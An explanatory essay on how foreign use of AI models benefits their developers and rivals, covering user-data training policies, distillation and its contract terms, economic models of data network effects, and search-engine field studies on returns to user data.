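# Foreign use of AI models and competition between countries: user data, feedback and distillation

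## How use of an AI model in one country could help developers in another

People in almost every country use AI models that companies in other countries built and operate. The most capable models, called frontier models, come mainly from developers in the United States and China, so much of the world's use is foreign use for those developers. Foreign use brings a developer revenue and a record of what people ask for and which answers satisfy them. People abroad also receive the model's answers, and a competing developer can train its own model on those answers, which researchers call distillation. How much the developer and its rivals each gain from foreign use affects who leads in AI and whether a government should want its companies to sell their models abroad.

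Suppose a programmer in Brazil pays for ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. A payment form on a client's website rejects valid card numbers, so the programmer gives the faulty code to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and asks it to fix the problem. The corrected code fails one of the programmer's tests. The programmer pastes in the error message, gets a second version that works, and clicks the thumbs-up button.

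OpenAI now has usage data from the session, including the request, a bad answer, the evidence that it was bad, a good answer and a rating. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individuals do in ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out. Even if they have opted out, giving a thumbs up or down can allow OpenAI to train on the whole conversation. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, adopted a similar policy in August 2025. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), the policy covers the free and paid consumer plans, and Anthropic keeps users' data for five years if they allow training.

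Both companies have different rules for business customers. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business plans or its API, which lets customers' software send requests directly to the model. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit training on customers' content, though the company may use any feedback they choose to send. So the amount of foreign use is a poor guide to how much training data it yields. A foreign bank may pay for a million API requests without contributing any training text.

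The programmer, meanwhile, has the repaired code and the explanation. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the programmer owns that answer but may not use it to develop models that compete with OpenAI. A rival developer could still obtain the problem and the stronger model's solution. The programmer might post the code and explanation on a public site, where the rival's web crawler collects them, or somebody might buy the conversation. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying third parties' conversations as a route that is much harder to close than direct collection.

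### Two benefits that call for opposite policies

Foreign use therefore benefits the operator, which receives fees, data and feedback. If the data improves the model and the better model draws more users, who supply more data, economists call the loop a data network effect. Foreign use also benefits a rival that distills the model, because the rival gets worked answers without having to build the model that produced them. If the rival uses a paid service, it also pays the operator, so the same sale can bring the operator revenue and help the rival improve its own model.

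A government would want the whole world to use its companies' models if it considered only what those companies gain, but limiting what rivals gain from that use would mean turning many foreigners away. Turning them away can also help rivals. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and RTÉ reported that the absence of American products spurred the growth of models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. Users refused by one country's companies can also turn to another country's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) tells users in its privacy policy that it stores their personal data in China and may use what they type to train and improve its models.

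The operator of a model gains from large numbers of ordinary users, most of whom will never train a model, while a rival needs only one organised buyer to benefit. In principle, a provider could keep its own gain and deny the rival's by serving everyone except competing developers, and providers try to do this through many of their contract terms. Rivals can get around these terms by using resold accounts or buying resold conversations.

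### Where outside data enters training

How much a log or a borrowed answer is worth depends on the stage of training at which a developer uses it.

A developer begins with pre-training, in which the model reads a vast amount of text and learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. In a notice about how it trains its models, Anthropic lists its sources as web pages, licensed datasets, material it generates itself, and conversations that users have allowed it to use or have sent as feedback. The company may use any of this material at any stage of training under the notice. DeepSeek describes a narrower practice. It says that pre-training does not need personal information and that it does not intentionally collect any for that purpose.

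Another model's answers can end up in pre-training data unintentionally, because people post so many of them online. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* describes this route and records DeepSeek's statement that it did not intentionally include text from OpenAI's models. Developers can also include a model's output deliberately. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a commentary on the dispute by a researcher who builds open models, points out that developers use a great many tokens to have a strong model clean and rewrite existing documents into a small amount of better training text.

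The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to reproduce good answers to example requests. The Brazilian programmer's session could serve as an example almost unchanged, with the request as the prompt and the working repair as the answer. OpenAI could use it, and so could a rival that had obtained a copy. Users may supply only a modest share of such examples. DeepSeek says, including in its model card for V3.2, that its own research team produces its question-and-answer pairs and that a small portion may draw on user input.

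In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well. Anthropic, for example, describes human reviewers who compare several answers to one prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. For code, a program can score the attempts by running tests. Usage data helps because users' ratings show which answers people prefer, and their requests provide realistic tasks.

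A developer can also use a rival's model in reinforcement learning to write tasks and grade attempts, but its own model has to make the attempts. According to Interconnects, a model in reinforcement learning has to learn from answers it generated itself, and generating them takes most of the computing power. A developer with the Brazilian session could keep the broken payment form and the test, but would have to discard the repair and let its own model try, perhaps thousands of times. Copied answers still help indirectly, since a model that has already learned good habits in fine-tuning will probably make better first attempts. But the more a frontier model's abilities come from reinforcement learning, the less of them another developer can copy by collecting its answers.

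### What distillation is

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) defines distillation as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model is called the teacher and the weaker one the student. The word originally had a narrower meaning. In the method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean published in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible output. These give the student more information than the answer alone. For example, a teacher completing "the capital of Australia is" will assign most of the probability to Canberra, some to Sydney and almost none to "banana", so the student also learns that Sydney is a more plausible answer than "banana".

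Commercial APIs do not give customers enough information to do this. People now usually use "distillation" to mean a simpler method, fine-tuning the student on the teacher's written answers. Many providers also hide the reasoning trace, the working a model writes before its final answer, which would be especially useful for training the student.

Distillation is in itself a common and legitimate practice. Large models are expensive to run, so a company will have its largest model answer many requests, train a smaller model on the answers, and sell the smaller one at a lower price. Anthropic says that frontier developers do this routinely. A distilled model can even outperform a larger one. Interconnects describes a period when Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

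A company can distil one of its own models into another without anyone else's permission. When the models belong to different companies, whether distillation is allowed depends on the stronger model's terms. An expert interviewed for the University of Michigan's *Unpacking DeepSeek* called distillation totally normal where the stronger model's licence permits it, and noted that OpenAI's terms do not. The American security agencies that accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in September 2026 also described the technique as legitimate and useful in research, as Kobie reported in *What is AI distillation?* (2026).

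### Closed models, open weights and the terms of use

The most relevant American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (maker of the Gemini models). Their leading models are closed, meaning the company keeps the trained parameters, or weights, on computers it controls, and customers send requests and receive answers. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (maker of the Kimi models), MiniMax, Alibaba (maker of Qwen) and Baidu. Several of them publish open weights, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek releases its weights under the MIT License, which places very few conditions on reuse. The American company Meta has also released open weights for its Llama models.

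Open weights change both benefits. When a company in Ohio runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own machines, DeepSeek gets no logs, ratings or fees. DeepSeek also runs a hosted chatbot, though, where it collects user data much as OpenAI does. With open weights, a rival doesn't need to collect answers through an API. It can get the full probabilities that the 2015 method requires by running the model itself, or skip distillation and continue training from the weights. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, notes that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models.

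The contracts differ as sharply as the release policies. OpenAI bars individual users from developing competing models with its output and from extracting output automatically. Its services agreement also bars business customers from developing competing models, with an exception defined in the contract. Anthropic forbids customers to train competing models or help anyone else do so. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives two reasons: a model trained on Claude's answers won't have Claude's safety measures, and customers should not use Anthropic's investment to build its direct competitors. Anthropic does allow customers to train narrow tools, such as programs that sort reviews into positive and negative. But it is unclear which tools are allowed, because the same page prohibits "using Outputs as training targets for models", and training a review sorter on Claude's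 verdicts would seem to do that.

DeepSeek (2025), by contrast, allows developers who use its API to train other models on the outputs, including by distillation. An American company can therefore train its models on DeepSeek's answers, but DeepSeek would break a contract by doing the same with Claude's or ChatGPT's.

Providers also restrict access by location. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* includes Brazil, India and Taiwan but not mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and OpenAI warns that it may block accounts that connect from elsewhere. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it extended the ban to companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate, and gave distillation as one of its reasons. Some users in China still reach American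 chatbots through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and commercial resellers offer access to Claude through networks of accounts.

The restrictions tightened in steps. By 2022 and 2023, API terms already banned training competing models. These bans mainly worried American academics and makers of small open models, though Interconnects reports no known action against any of the smaller builders. China had long blocked ChatGPT, but Chinese developers could still use OpenAI's models through the API until the company cut off access in July 2024, according to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*. In early 2025 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and that September Anthropic changed its ownership rule. In 2026 Anthropic and then the US government accused several Chinese developers of large-scale distillation.

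### What kinds of evidence there are

Companies hold the logs that would show most directly how much each side gains, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. To study the operator's gain, economists can model the conditions under which extra users produce a lasting lead, though the models don't establish whether AI meets those conditions. Field studies of search engines and face recognition measured how additional data affected real products, but those products learn differently from a language model. Reports from the developers of coding assistants and chatbots cover products that do use language models, but companies choose which results to publish.

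The cleanest evidence of how much a rival gains comes from experiments, in which researchers choose which teacher model a student model learns from and how many answers it sees. These experiments usually use models far smaller than the frontier. Companies and governments have also published counts of suspicious exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer. A count can show that somebody collected answers and how many, but not how much better the resulting model became. Developers may also describe their own methods in documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government records. Researchers also look for a teacher's habits in a student's answers, but they have to rule out that the student picked them up from the open web.

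The capability gap, meaning how far one group's best model trails another's, reflects both gains. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If the trailing group relies heavily on distillation to keep up, the gap should widen when a provider cuts off access, although changes in chip supplies, spending and research methods over the same months can also affect it.

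## The economic case that more users bring a lasting lead

A strong enough data network effect would let the company with the most users pull further and further ahead of its rivals. Economists have worked out conditions under which this happens. It depends mostly on how soon extra data stops helping and whether rivals can get the same improvement some other way.

### Learning across users and within one user

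*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020; published in The RAND Journal of Economics in 2023) models two companies that improve their products by learning from customers. The paper distinguishes two kinds of learning. In across-user learning, what a company learns from one customer improves the product for everybody. Google Maps, for example, predicts traffic better for every driver when more drivers use it. In within-user learning, the company learns only about the customer it is serving, as when a Nest thermostat learns what temperature its owner likes in the evening.

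A coding assistant can do both. If OpenAI trains on the Brazilian programmer's broken payment form, Codex may get better at payment forms for everyone. Storing the programmer's code layout preferences would improve Codex only for that programmer.

In the model, an incumbent and an entrant with the same production cost compete forever and set prices in every period. Each product gives customers a basic value that doesn't depend on data, plus an extra value that grows with the number of customers the company has already served. The extra value usually reaches a ceiling, though Hagiu and Wright show that their results also hold without one. Customers know how good both products are and buy whichever offers more for the money.

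Since today's customers make tomorrow's product better, a company may sell below cost to win them. How far below depends on how much more profit it expects if it wins them than if it loses them. Hagiu and Wright start from the point at which both companies have learned all they can and work backwards. This gives them the amount by which the entrant's basic product must be better for the entrant to win, which I will call the entrant's handicap, H:

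H = (1 − δ) × (g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + …)

Here g₀ is the incumbent's current lead from data, g₁ is its lead after each company has had one more period of customers, g₂ is its lead after two more, and so on. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight companies put on next period's profit relative to this period's.

Suppose data can add at most 10 points to a product's value, the incumbent already has all 10, the entrant has none, and δ is 0.9. If the entrant gains 5 points in each of two periods, its handicap is 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × 5), or about 1.5 points. If it gains 1 point in each of ten periods, the handicap is about 4.1 points. The incumbent is 10 points ahead today in both cases, but its lead is worth nearly three times as much when the entrant learns slowly.

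The company with more data today can still lose. If an entrant's basic product is good enough to make up for having less data, the entrant wins immediately by selling cheaply while it learns, and it keeps winning. Otherwise the incumbent wins every period. An entrant that starts with less data can win if it has a better learning method, so that its product keeps improving after the incumbent's has stopped, and if both companies care enough about the future.

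Hagiu and Wright assume that all customers are alike, so one company gets the whole market in each period. The model is therefore useful for working out which company wins, but much less so for working out whether several could share the market.

The handicap is the same when all the learning is within-user, but the winner earns less. A customer whose thermostat has learned their habits loses that benefit by switching. Customers know that once they are attached to one company, its rival will have less to offer them, so they want a lower price now in return.

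Learning from all users and learning about each user can together give an incumbent a hold over customers that neither gives alone. Suppose two free chatbots both improve with everyone's use and both remember each user. Someone who picks the less popular one gets a worse product, and has to build up a new history if they switch later. People therefore want to choose the chatbot they expect others to choose, and the incumbent can win with an inferior product because people expect it to win. In this version of the model, the effect would disappear if the chatbots stopped either remembering each user or learning from all of them. In *Data-enabled learning*, a later article on policy, Hagiu and Wright judge that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as those of a telephone network, and less likely to lock customers in.

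### When one company takes the whole market

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, reach a much bleaker result for the smaller company. Their two companies can't change their prices and compete on quality instead, taking turns to invest. With equal quality each gets half the customers, and a company that is one unit ahead gets all of them. Raising quality by an amount x costs a company

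γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is its share of customers in the previous period, γ is the general difficulty of improving the product, and α is the importance of user data. A company with every customer pays nothing for the second part of the cost, and a company with no customers pays all of it.

Suppose α is 0.6. A company with 60% of the customers pays 0.24 per unit of improvement in the second part, and its rival with 40% pays 0.36. The larger company can afford to improve more, which wins it customers and makes its next improvement even cheaper. If the rival loses its last customer, its cost rises to at least 0.6 per unit, but a unit of quality would bring in only 0.5 of extra revenue that period, so it gives up.

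Economists say that a market has tipped when one company has taken it over in this way. Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that over a long enough period their market tips from almost any starting point. Both companies can keep some customers throughout only if the initial difference in quality falls within a certain range. With α at 0.6, γ at 1 and 40 periods, that range is at most about 0.01 wide, out of a possible 2. After the market tips, the loser has no reason to invest, because the winner can match any improvement more cheaply, and the winner has little reason to invest either. An entrant with the same technology as the incumbent would need more than half the customers immediately after its launch to have any chance of winning.

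How far this result applies to AI depends on two assumptions. The first, which Prüfer and Schottmüller state, is that quality has no upper limit. With a limit, the leader would eventually run out of improvements and the smaller company would catch up, as long as some customers kept choosing it. The second is that a company's costs depend on its share of customers, regardless of how many customers there are. A company with 10% of a thousand users therefore gets the same small discount as one with 10% of a billion. But the second company has 100 million users, and if returns to data diminish at all quickly, that may be nearly as good as having a billion.

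So far the market for language models hasn't tipped. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight over three years, and a developer typically keeps that position for only a few months. The number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, concludes that fears of data monopolies in AI are overstated, because developers can buy training data or get it free, and start-ups with better algorithms have competed well against technology giants with far more user data. The OECD, however, lists data feedback loops among several forces that could still entrench the leaders, and three years is a short time in which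 to rule out tipping.

### What ten times the users would buy

Neither model specifies how quickly extra users stop helping, and a simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a product's error is proportional to n^−b, where n is the number of users supplying data and b is larger when data helps more. The figures below are illustrative, not measurements of any product, and compare a leader with a rival that has a tenth as many users and an error of 100.

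| | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in error from ten times the users | 21% | 68% |
| Users needed to halve the error | 1,024 times as many | 4 times as many |
| Leader's error | 79 | 32 |
| Leader's lead | 21 | 68 |
| Lead if the rival recovers half of it by distillation | 10 | 34 |
| Lead if the rival recovers 80% of it | 4 | 14 |

If b is 0.5, a company with ten times as many users as its rival has less than a third of the rival's error, a difference most customers would notice. If b is 0.1, the company's error is only about a fifth lower, and the rival could plausibly make up the difference with better researchers or more computing power.

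Distillation shrinks the lead in both columns. If the rival uses it to recover half of the leader's gain when b is 0.1, the rival's error falls from 100 to about 90. To reach that error with its own users' data, the rival would have needed about three times as many users.

Copying half of a lead can also remove more than half of its commercial value. The entrant in the earlier illustration needed ten periods to learn everything and had a handicap of 4.1 points. If distillation gives it 5 of the 10 points at the start, its handicap falls to about 1.3, because the remaining lead is smaller and the entrant needs only half as long to close it.

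*Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright's plainer account of their research, lists copying as one of seven reasons why a lead in data may not last. If everyone can see an improvement, a rival can copy it without the data that led to it. Hagiu and Wright contrast this with improvements hidden in a company's internal processes, such as the way a call centre assigns difficult calls to experienced staff. A language model falls between the two, because its weights are hidden but every answer customers receive reveals something about what the model can do.

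Prüfer and Schottmüller thought user data was especially safe from rivals, because the leader keeps its data even if another company hires away its engineers. Distillation weakens that protection, because a rival can train on the model's answers, which reflect part of what the model learned from the data. The effect resembles that of a policy Prüfer and Schottmüller analyse, a law that forces companies to share their user data. Under that law, improvements cost each company what they would if it served every customer, which removes the cause of tipping. They also find that the leader keeps its incentive to innovate. I doubt this holds for distillation, because a company that distils gets part of the leader's improvement, whereas under data sharing it would still have to pay for its own.

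Customers don't necessarily gain from copying either, at least at first. Hagiu and Wright find that an entrant that expects to get the incumbent's data later has less reason to sell cheaply now. The incumbent then faces weaker competition and can charge more until the entrant gets the data. An AI developer that expected to distil its rival's next model might similarly spend less on attracting users.

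*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), an economist's study for the Bank of Italy, gives a reason to expect distillation to recover less of a lead on long tasks. If a student model has a 1% chance at each step of doing something its teacher would not have done, the chance that it departs from the teacher's path at least once is about 10% over 10 steps and about 63% over 100. After a departure, the student may be in a situation that the teacher's examples never covered, so it may not have learned how to recover. A developer can teach this through reinforcement learning, but that requires its own tasks and computing power. A rival using distillation might therefore recover 80% of the lead on short questions and far less on a programming job that takes hours.

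Small differences in error can also matter more than the table suggests. Hagiu and Wright give the example of collision-warning systems for cars. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99.99% takes a great deal of extra driving data and may decide whether anyone can safely use the product. Hardly anyone would care about the same improvement in film recommendations.

### Data, revenue and dependence

Users can help a company stay ahead by providing data, paying for computing power, and coming to depend on its product. People who argue for winning users abroad often treat these as a single advantage, although each requires different conditions.

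The advantage from data fades if returns diminish quickly. At b = 0.1, a company that already has 100 million users gains little from the next 10 million of the same kind. The developer probably learns nothing from the ten-millionth person to ask for help with an English cover letter, but it may learn a lot from the first thousand people writing in a language the model handles badly. Foreign users could therefore remain valuable after domestic users no longer are, because they bring unfamiliar languages, laws and problems. The OECD notes that many languages still lack support from most models and that models perform significantly worse outside English. This benefit is probably largest in the markets that bring in the least revenue.

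The data also has to suit the task. Hagiu and Wright give the example of x.ai, a start-up (unrelated to Elon Musk's company of that name) whose software arranged meetings by email. Google, a potential competitor, had a vast store of calendars and messages, but the start-up's founder said none of this data was useful because none of it recorded people negotiating with a software agent. Similarly, a developer with a billion chatbot conversations could have very little data on how an agent should run a company's accounts.

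Revenue doesn't depend on b. Ten times as many customers paying the same price bring in ten times the money, whether or not their conversations are useful as training data. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. That is $100 per subscriber for a company with 10 million subscribers, and $10 for one with 100 million. The larger company can charge less or train a bigger model. Spending on this scale is already normal. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology companies made $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

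Revenue is still a weaker advantage than it looks. Serving customers takes computing power that the company could have used for training, and larger training runs have diminishing returns too. A rival can also get money from investors, a government or a profitable parent company such as Alibaba. If it distils the leader's model, it can improve its own model and force the leader to cut prices.

A rival that catches up in quality may still lack the means to serve the customers it attracts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came close to the best American models in benchmark tests. According to Taboga, Moonshot then had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

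Customers can also stay dependent on a provider when the returns from additional users diminish quickly, because of what they would lose by leaving. Taboga lists saved conversations, coding agents that a company has connected to its own systems, and internal tests designed around one model's behaviour. These still make switching harder after the provider has stopped learning from new users. Distillation doesn't remove these obstacles either, because a rival that copies Claude's answers doesn't obtain a customer's saved settings.

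The evidence on how firmly this holds customers is mixed. Between May and September 2025, customers paid a lot to stay with closed models, which handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many developers' models. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. But by Taboga's own estimates, the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in one week of January 2026 to 23% in one week of July.

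Their use on the marketplace still nearly tripled over those six months, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, because the total grew so fast. OpenRouter is also designed to make switching easy, whereas a bank that has spent a year getting one provider through its security checks will switch more slowly. But large savings can persuade companies to switch. Taboga cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

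### From companies to countries

Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist, investor and former president of Google China, made the best-known version of the data argument for a whole country. In the 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, Lee argued that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which brilliant researchers mattered less. According to a summary in Fortune (2018), Lee's view was that engineers now needed only to be competent, and that access to vast quantities of data mattered most.

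China had more than 800 million internet users, who did much of their daily business by phone. *China's oceans of everyday data* (Coyne, 2020) quotes a passage from Lee's book that describes companies recording where people are, how they commute and when they buy groceries. Lee wrote that if data was the new oil, China was the new Saudi Arabia. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* describes a talk on the book in which Lee predicted that China could overtake the United States in business AI in as little as two years.

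Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology, replied in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019) that data has at least five dimensions and that China led in only some. Chinese companies knew more about each user's life offline and had better access to data from public cameras. American companies had more accurate and better organised records, and more varied users. Sheehan thought Lee's comparison of data quantity was misleading because most of the American companies' users were abroad. WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, had 1.1 billion users, while Facebook had 2.3 billion.

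The formula from the illustration gives a rough estimate of how much this disagreement matters. With b at 0.1, a company with 800 million users would have about 9% less error than one with 300 million, which is roughly what each could hope for from its home country alone. With Sheehan's worldwide figures, the advantage reverses, and Facebook's error would be about 7% lower than WeChat's. With b at 0.5, the two gaps would be 39% and 31%. Lee's conclusion therefore holds only if data keeps helping at very large scale and American companies fail to make up the difference with users abroad.

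It also treats a country as one company. In both economic models the advantage belongs to whichever company holds the data, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, has no obvious reason to share its data with Baidu or Alibaba. Much of the detailed personal data Lee described would also help with within-user learning. Knowing when somebody in Chengdu buys groceries helps a company keep that customer but does little to help it win customers in Jakarta.

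Lee's two-year forecast looks wrong for language models. When Kimi K3 came out in 2026, it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Lee was forecasting the use of AI in business, which the index doesn't measure. Sheehan was closer on another point, warning in the 2019 article that if AI systems could generate their own training data, as the game-playing program AlphaGo Zero did, user data would become less valuable and chips and research talent more valuable. Reinforcement learning has since become central to training frontier models.

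Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, agrees with Lee that invention gets too much attention but draws a different lesson. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change the balance of power when they spread throughout a country's economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, yet the United States pulled ahead economically, which Ding largely credits to American industry's wide adoption of new machinery. Spreading a technology takes large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt it to particular trades.

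Ding's argument doesn't depend on a data loop, so fast-diminishing returns don't weaken it. But it implies that foreign use also benefits the user's country. When a Brazilian manufacturer uses ChatGPT to run its factory better, OpenAI receives a subscription and Brazil gets a more productive factory. The OECD similarly says that countries without leading AI developers can still gain productivity from imported models, but will capture only a limited share of the profits from developing them. On Ding's view, a government should care more about how many of its own companies use AI models, whoever makes them, than about how many foreigners use its companies' models.

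The US government has pursued foreign users directly. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which set up a programme to help American companies sell complete packages abroad, including chips, cloud services, models and applications. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published the same month, called for exports to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The plan warned that those countries would turn to rivals of the United States if it did not meet their demand.

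The government's case rests much more on dependence than on data. It wants other countries to rely on American technology so that they do not rely on Chinese technology. Quickly diminishing returns to data would do little to weaken that argument or the hope of earning revenue. Sales of these packages might bring in very little training data anyway, because governments and large companies usually buy on business terms, which rule out training on customers' data by default.

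The more serious difficulty is that buyers can foresee becoming dependent. In Hagiu and Wright's model, customers who expect to become attached to a supplier demand a lower price at the start, which cuts the supplier's profit. A foreign government choosing an AI supplier for its tax system has even more reason to bargain. The OECD warns that countries relying on imported AI expose themselves to price rises, interruptions and export controls. A cautious buyer might insist on being able to switch providers, or choose a model with open weights, which no foreign company can turn off. The more the United States stresses the strategic value of other countries' dependence on it, the more reason those countries have to ask for such terms.

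## Field studies of user data in search engines and face recognition

Theory does not settle how quickly extra user data stops helping. The most credible measurements come from two older products, search engines and face recognition. Search companies record every query and click, so researchers can compare the results for the same query when the search engine had more or less data. In China, public records show which face-recognition firms won police contracts and what software they released afterwards. Outsiders have rarely been able to see a chatbot company's data this clearly.

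### Why rare searches need more data

If ten people search for "residents' parking permit Leipzig" and eight of them skip the first result and click the third, the search engine can move the third result to the top for the eleventh person. This is the simplest form of across-user learning, and it works best when many people type the same query.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. One night in April 2020, Cliqz varied how much click data its algorithm could use, while keeping the algorithm and its index of web pages fixed. It produced results for 5,000 German users' queries at twelve levels of data, from 0.1% to 100% of its click data. Two research assistants and about 560 paid online workers then rated a sample of the results, covering 493 queries,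 on a seven-point scale. They also rated Google's and Bing's results for those queries, without knowing which search engine had produced which list.

For popular queries, Cliqz's results improved until it was using about 20% of its data and then hardly improved. At that point, raters found them about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones.

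The number of searches explains most of this. People made each of the most popular queries in the sample about 72 times a week on average, so a fifth of the data still leaves about 14 searches a week, which is enough to see which page people prefer. They made each of the rarest queries about once a week, so a fifth of the data leaves one search every five weeks, and that person might have clicked the wrong link. Rare queries also make up most of a search engine's traffic, with the two least popular of the study's five query groups accounting for 74%.

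The experiment may exaggerate how much the last portion of data improves results for rare queries. To simulate having less data, Cliqz reduced each page's click count in proportion and rounded down. A page with ten clicks kept five at the 50% level, but a page with a single click lost it even at the 90% level. Klein and colleagues think their estimates are cautious overall, because a company that really had less data would have noisier counts and a less well-trained algorithm.

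### What Google's data would do for Bing

Cliqz was tiny and closed soon after the experiment. For understanding competition between large AI developers, it is more useful to know what extra data does for a company that already has a lot. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, using internal logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

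Allcott and colleagues followed 43,991 queries that Bing had no record of from the previous year and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. They counted only the improvement that came from Bing changing which page it ranked first, because click rates can also change when people search for different reasons. When a story breaks, for example, people click to read about it, but a week later they may only want to check a date, which they can see without clicking.

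Increasing the data from 1 search to 5,000 raised the click rate by about 6 percentage points. Each doubling added roughly half a point, so going from 2,500 searches to 5,000 helped about as much as going from 5 to 10. The researchers estimate that if Bing had Google's data as well as its own, people would click its top result in 24.8% of searches instead of 23.5%.

That is a small gain from a lot of data, since Google has about eight times Bing's share of searches on American desktop computers. Under the earlier formula, with b at 0.1, eight times the data would cut errors by about 19%. If every search without a click on Bing's top result counted as an error, Google's data would cut Bing's errors by less than 2%. The comparison is rough, because people often find what they want in the second result or on the results page. But it suggests that Bing already gets most of the benefit of click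 data.

Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, because it uses new queries to predict what would happen with established ones. Microsoft supplied the data, three of the five authors used to work at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has been a litigation consultant for Google.

The Cliqz and Bing results are compatible. Raters in the Cliqz study found that Bing's quality fell only a little on rare queries, so Bing, in second place, seems to have had enough data to handle them, while Cliqz, a small entrant, did not. A lead in user data may therefore do more to keep out newcomers than to give one established company an advantage over another. Among AI developers, such a lead would then be a bigger problem for a start-up in Nairobi than for Alibaba.

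In *Complementarities in learning from data*, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) studied Yahoo search logs and found that the search engine learned more efficiently from its users as a whole when it had more data on each one. One possible reason is that a person's history makes a click easier to interpret. If someone who has been reading about cars searches for "jaguar" and clicks on a dealership, the search engine has less reason to think that a biology student would want the same page. Counting only the number of users would then understate the advantage of a company that also has a lot of data on each of them. However, Schäfer and Sapi did not run an experiment, and queries with more data may differ in other ways.

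### Better results did not bring many more users

A data network effect also requires people to notice that a product has improved and switch to it. Allcott and colleagues tested this with 2,354 desktop users, 96% of whom mainly used Google. They offered some of the Google users money to make Bing their default for two weeks. For part of this group, a browser extension made Bing worse by reversing the order of its results.

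People noticed the reversed results and rated them as less relevant. But when they could choose freely again, Bing's share was only 3.4 percentage points lower in the group that had seen the reversed results, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The true effect could be as large as 9 points, but reversing the results changed Bing's quality much more than Google's data would.

Trying Bing had a larger effect. Of the Google users who switched for $10, 33% chose to stay with Bing after the payments ended. When the researchers asked other Google users to pick a search engine without trying Bing first, only 1.2% picked Bing. Many people apparently used Google because they had never found out that they would be happy with another search engine.

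Allcott and colleagues then used these results to simulate the American desktop search market. In the simulation, giving Bing all of Google's data left Google's share unchanged at 88.9%. Making everyone attentive and well informed about both products raised Bing's share from 11% to 24%.

Klein and colleagues support data sharing, which they consider necessary for competition but probably not sufficient. They note that Google's worldwide share stayed at about 90% after Microsoft added ChatGPT to Bing in February 2023, and they offer this as a test of whether data matters more than a better algorithm. The experiment with Google users suggests a simpler explanation, that most people never tried the improved Bing.

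If chatbots are similar, a company that becomes the default in a country could keep its users there for years even if their data hardly improves the model. But businesses that buy AI models probably care more about quality and price than people choosing a free search engine do.

### Small search engines that learned from larger ones

Search companies learned from each other's products long before the dispute over distillation. Cliqz's browser software recorded what people searched for, the results they saw and the links they clicked, even when they used Google or Bing. Cliqz removed identifying details and added the records to its own data, so it could learn from how people responded to Google's results without Google's cooperation.

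Lei, Chen and Sen (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, worked with a smaller Chinese search company that got some of its search suggestions, the completions that appear as somebody types, from the market leader's API. When the researchers removed this source for a randomly chosen group of users, the click rate on suggestions fell by 4.6%, according to Klein and colleagues.

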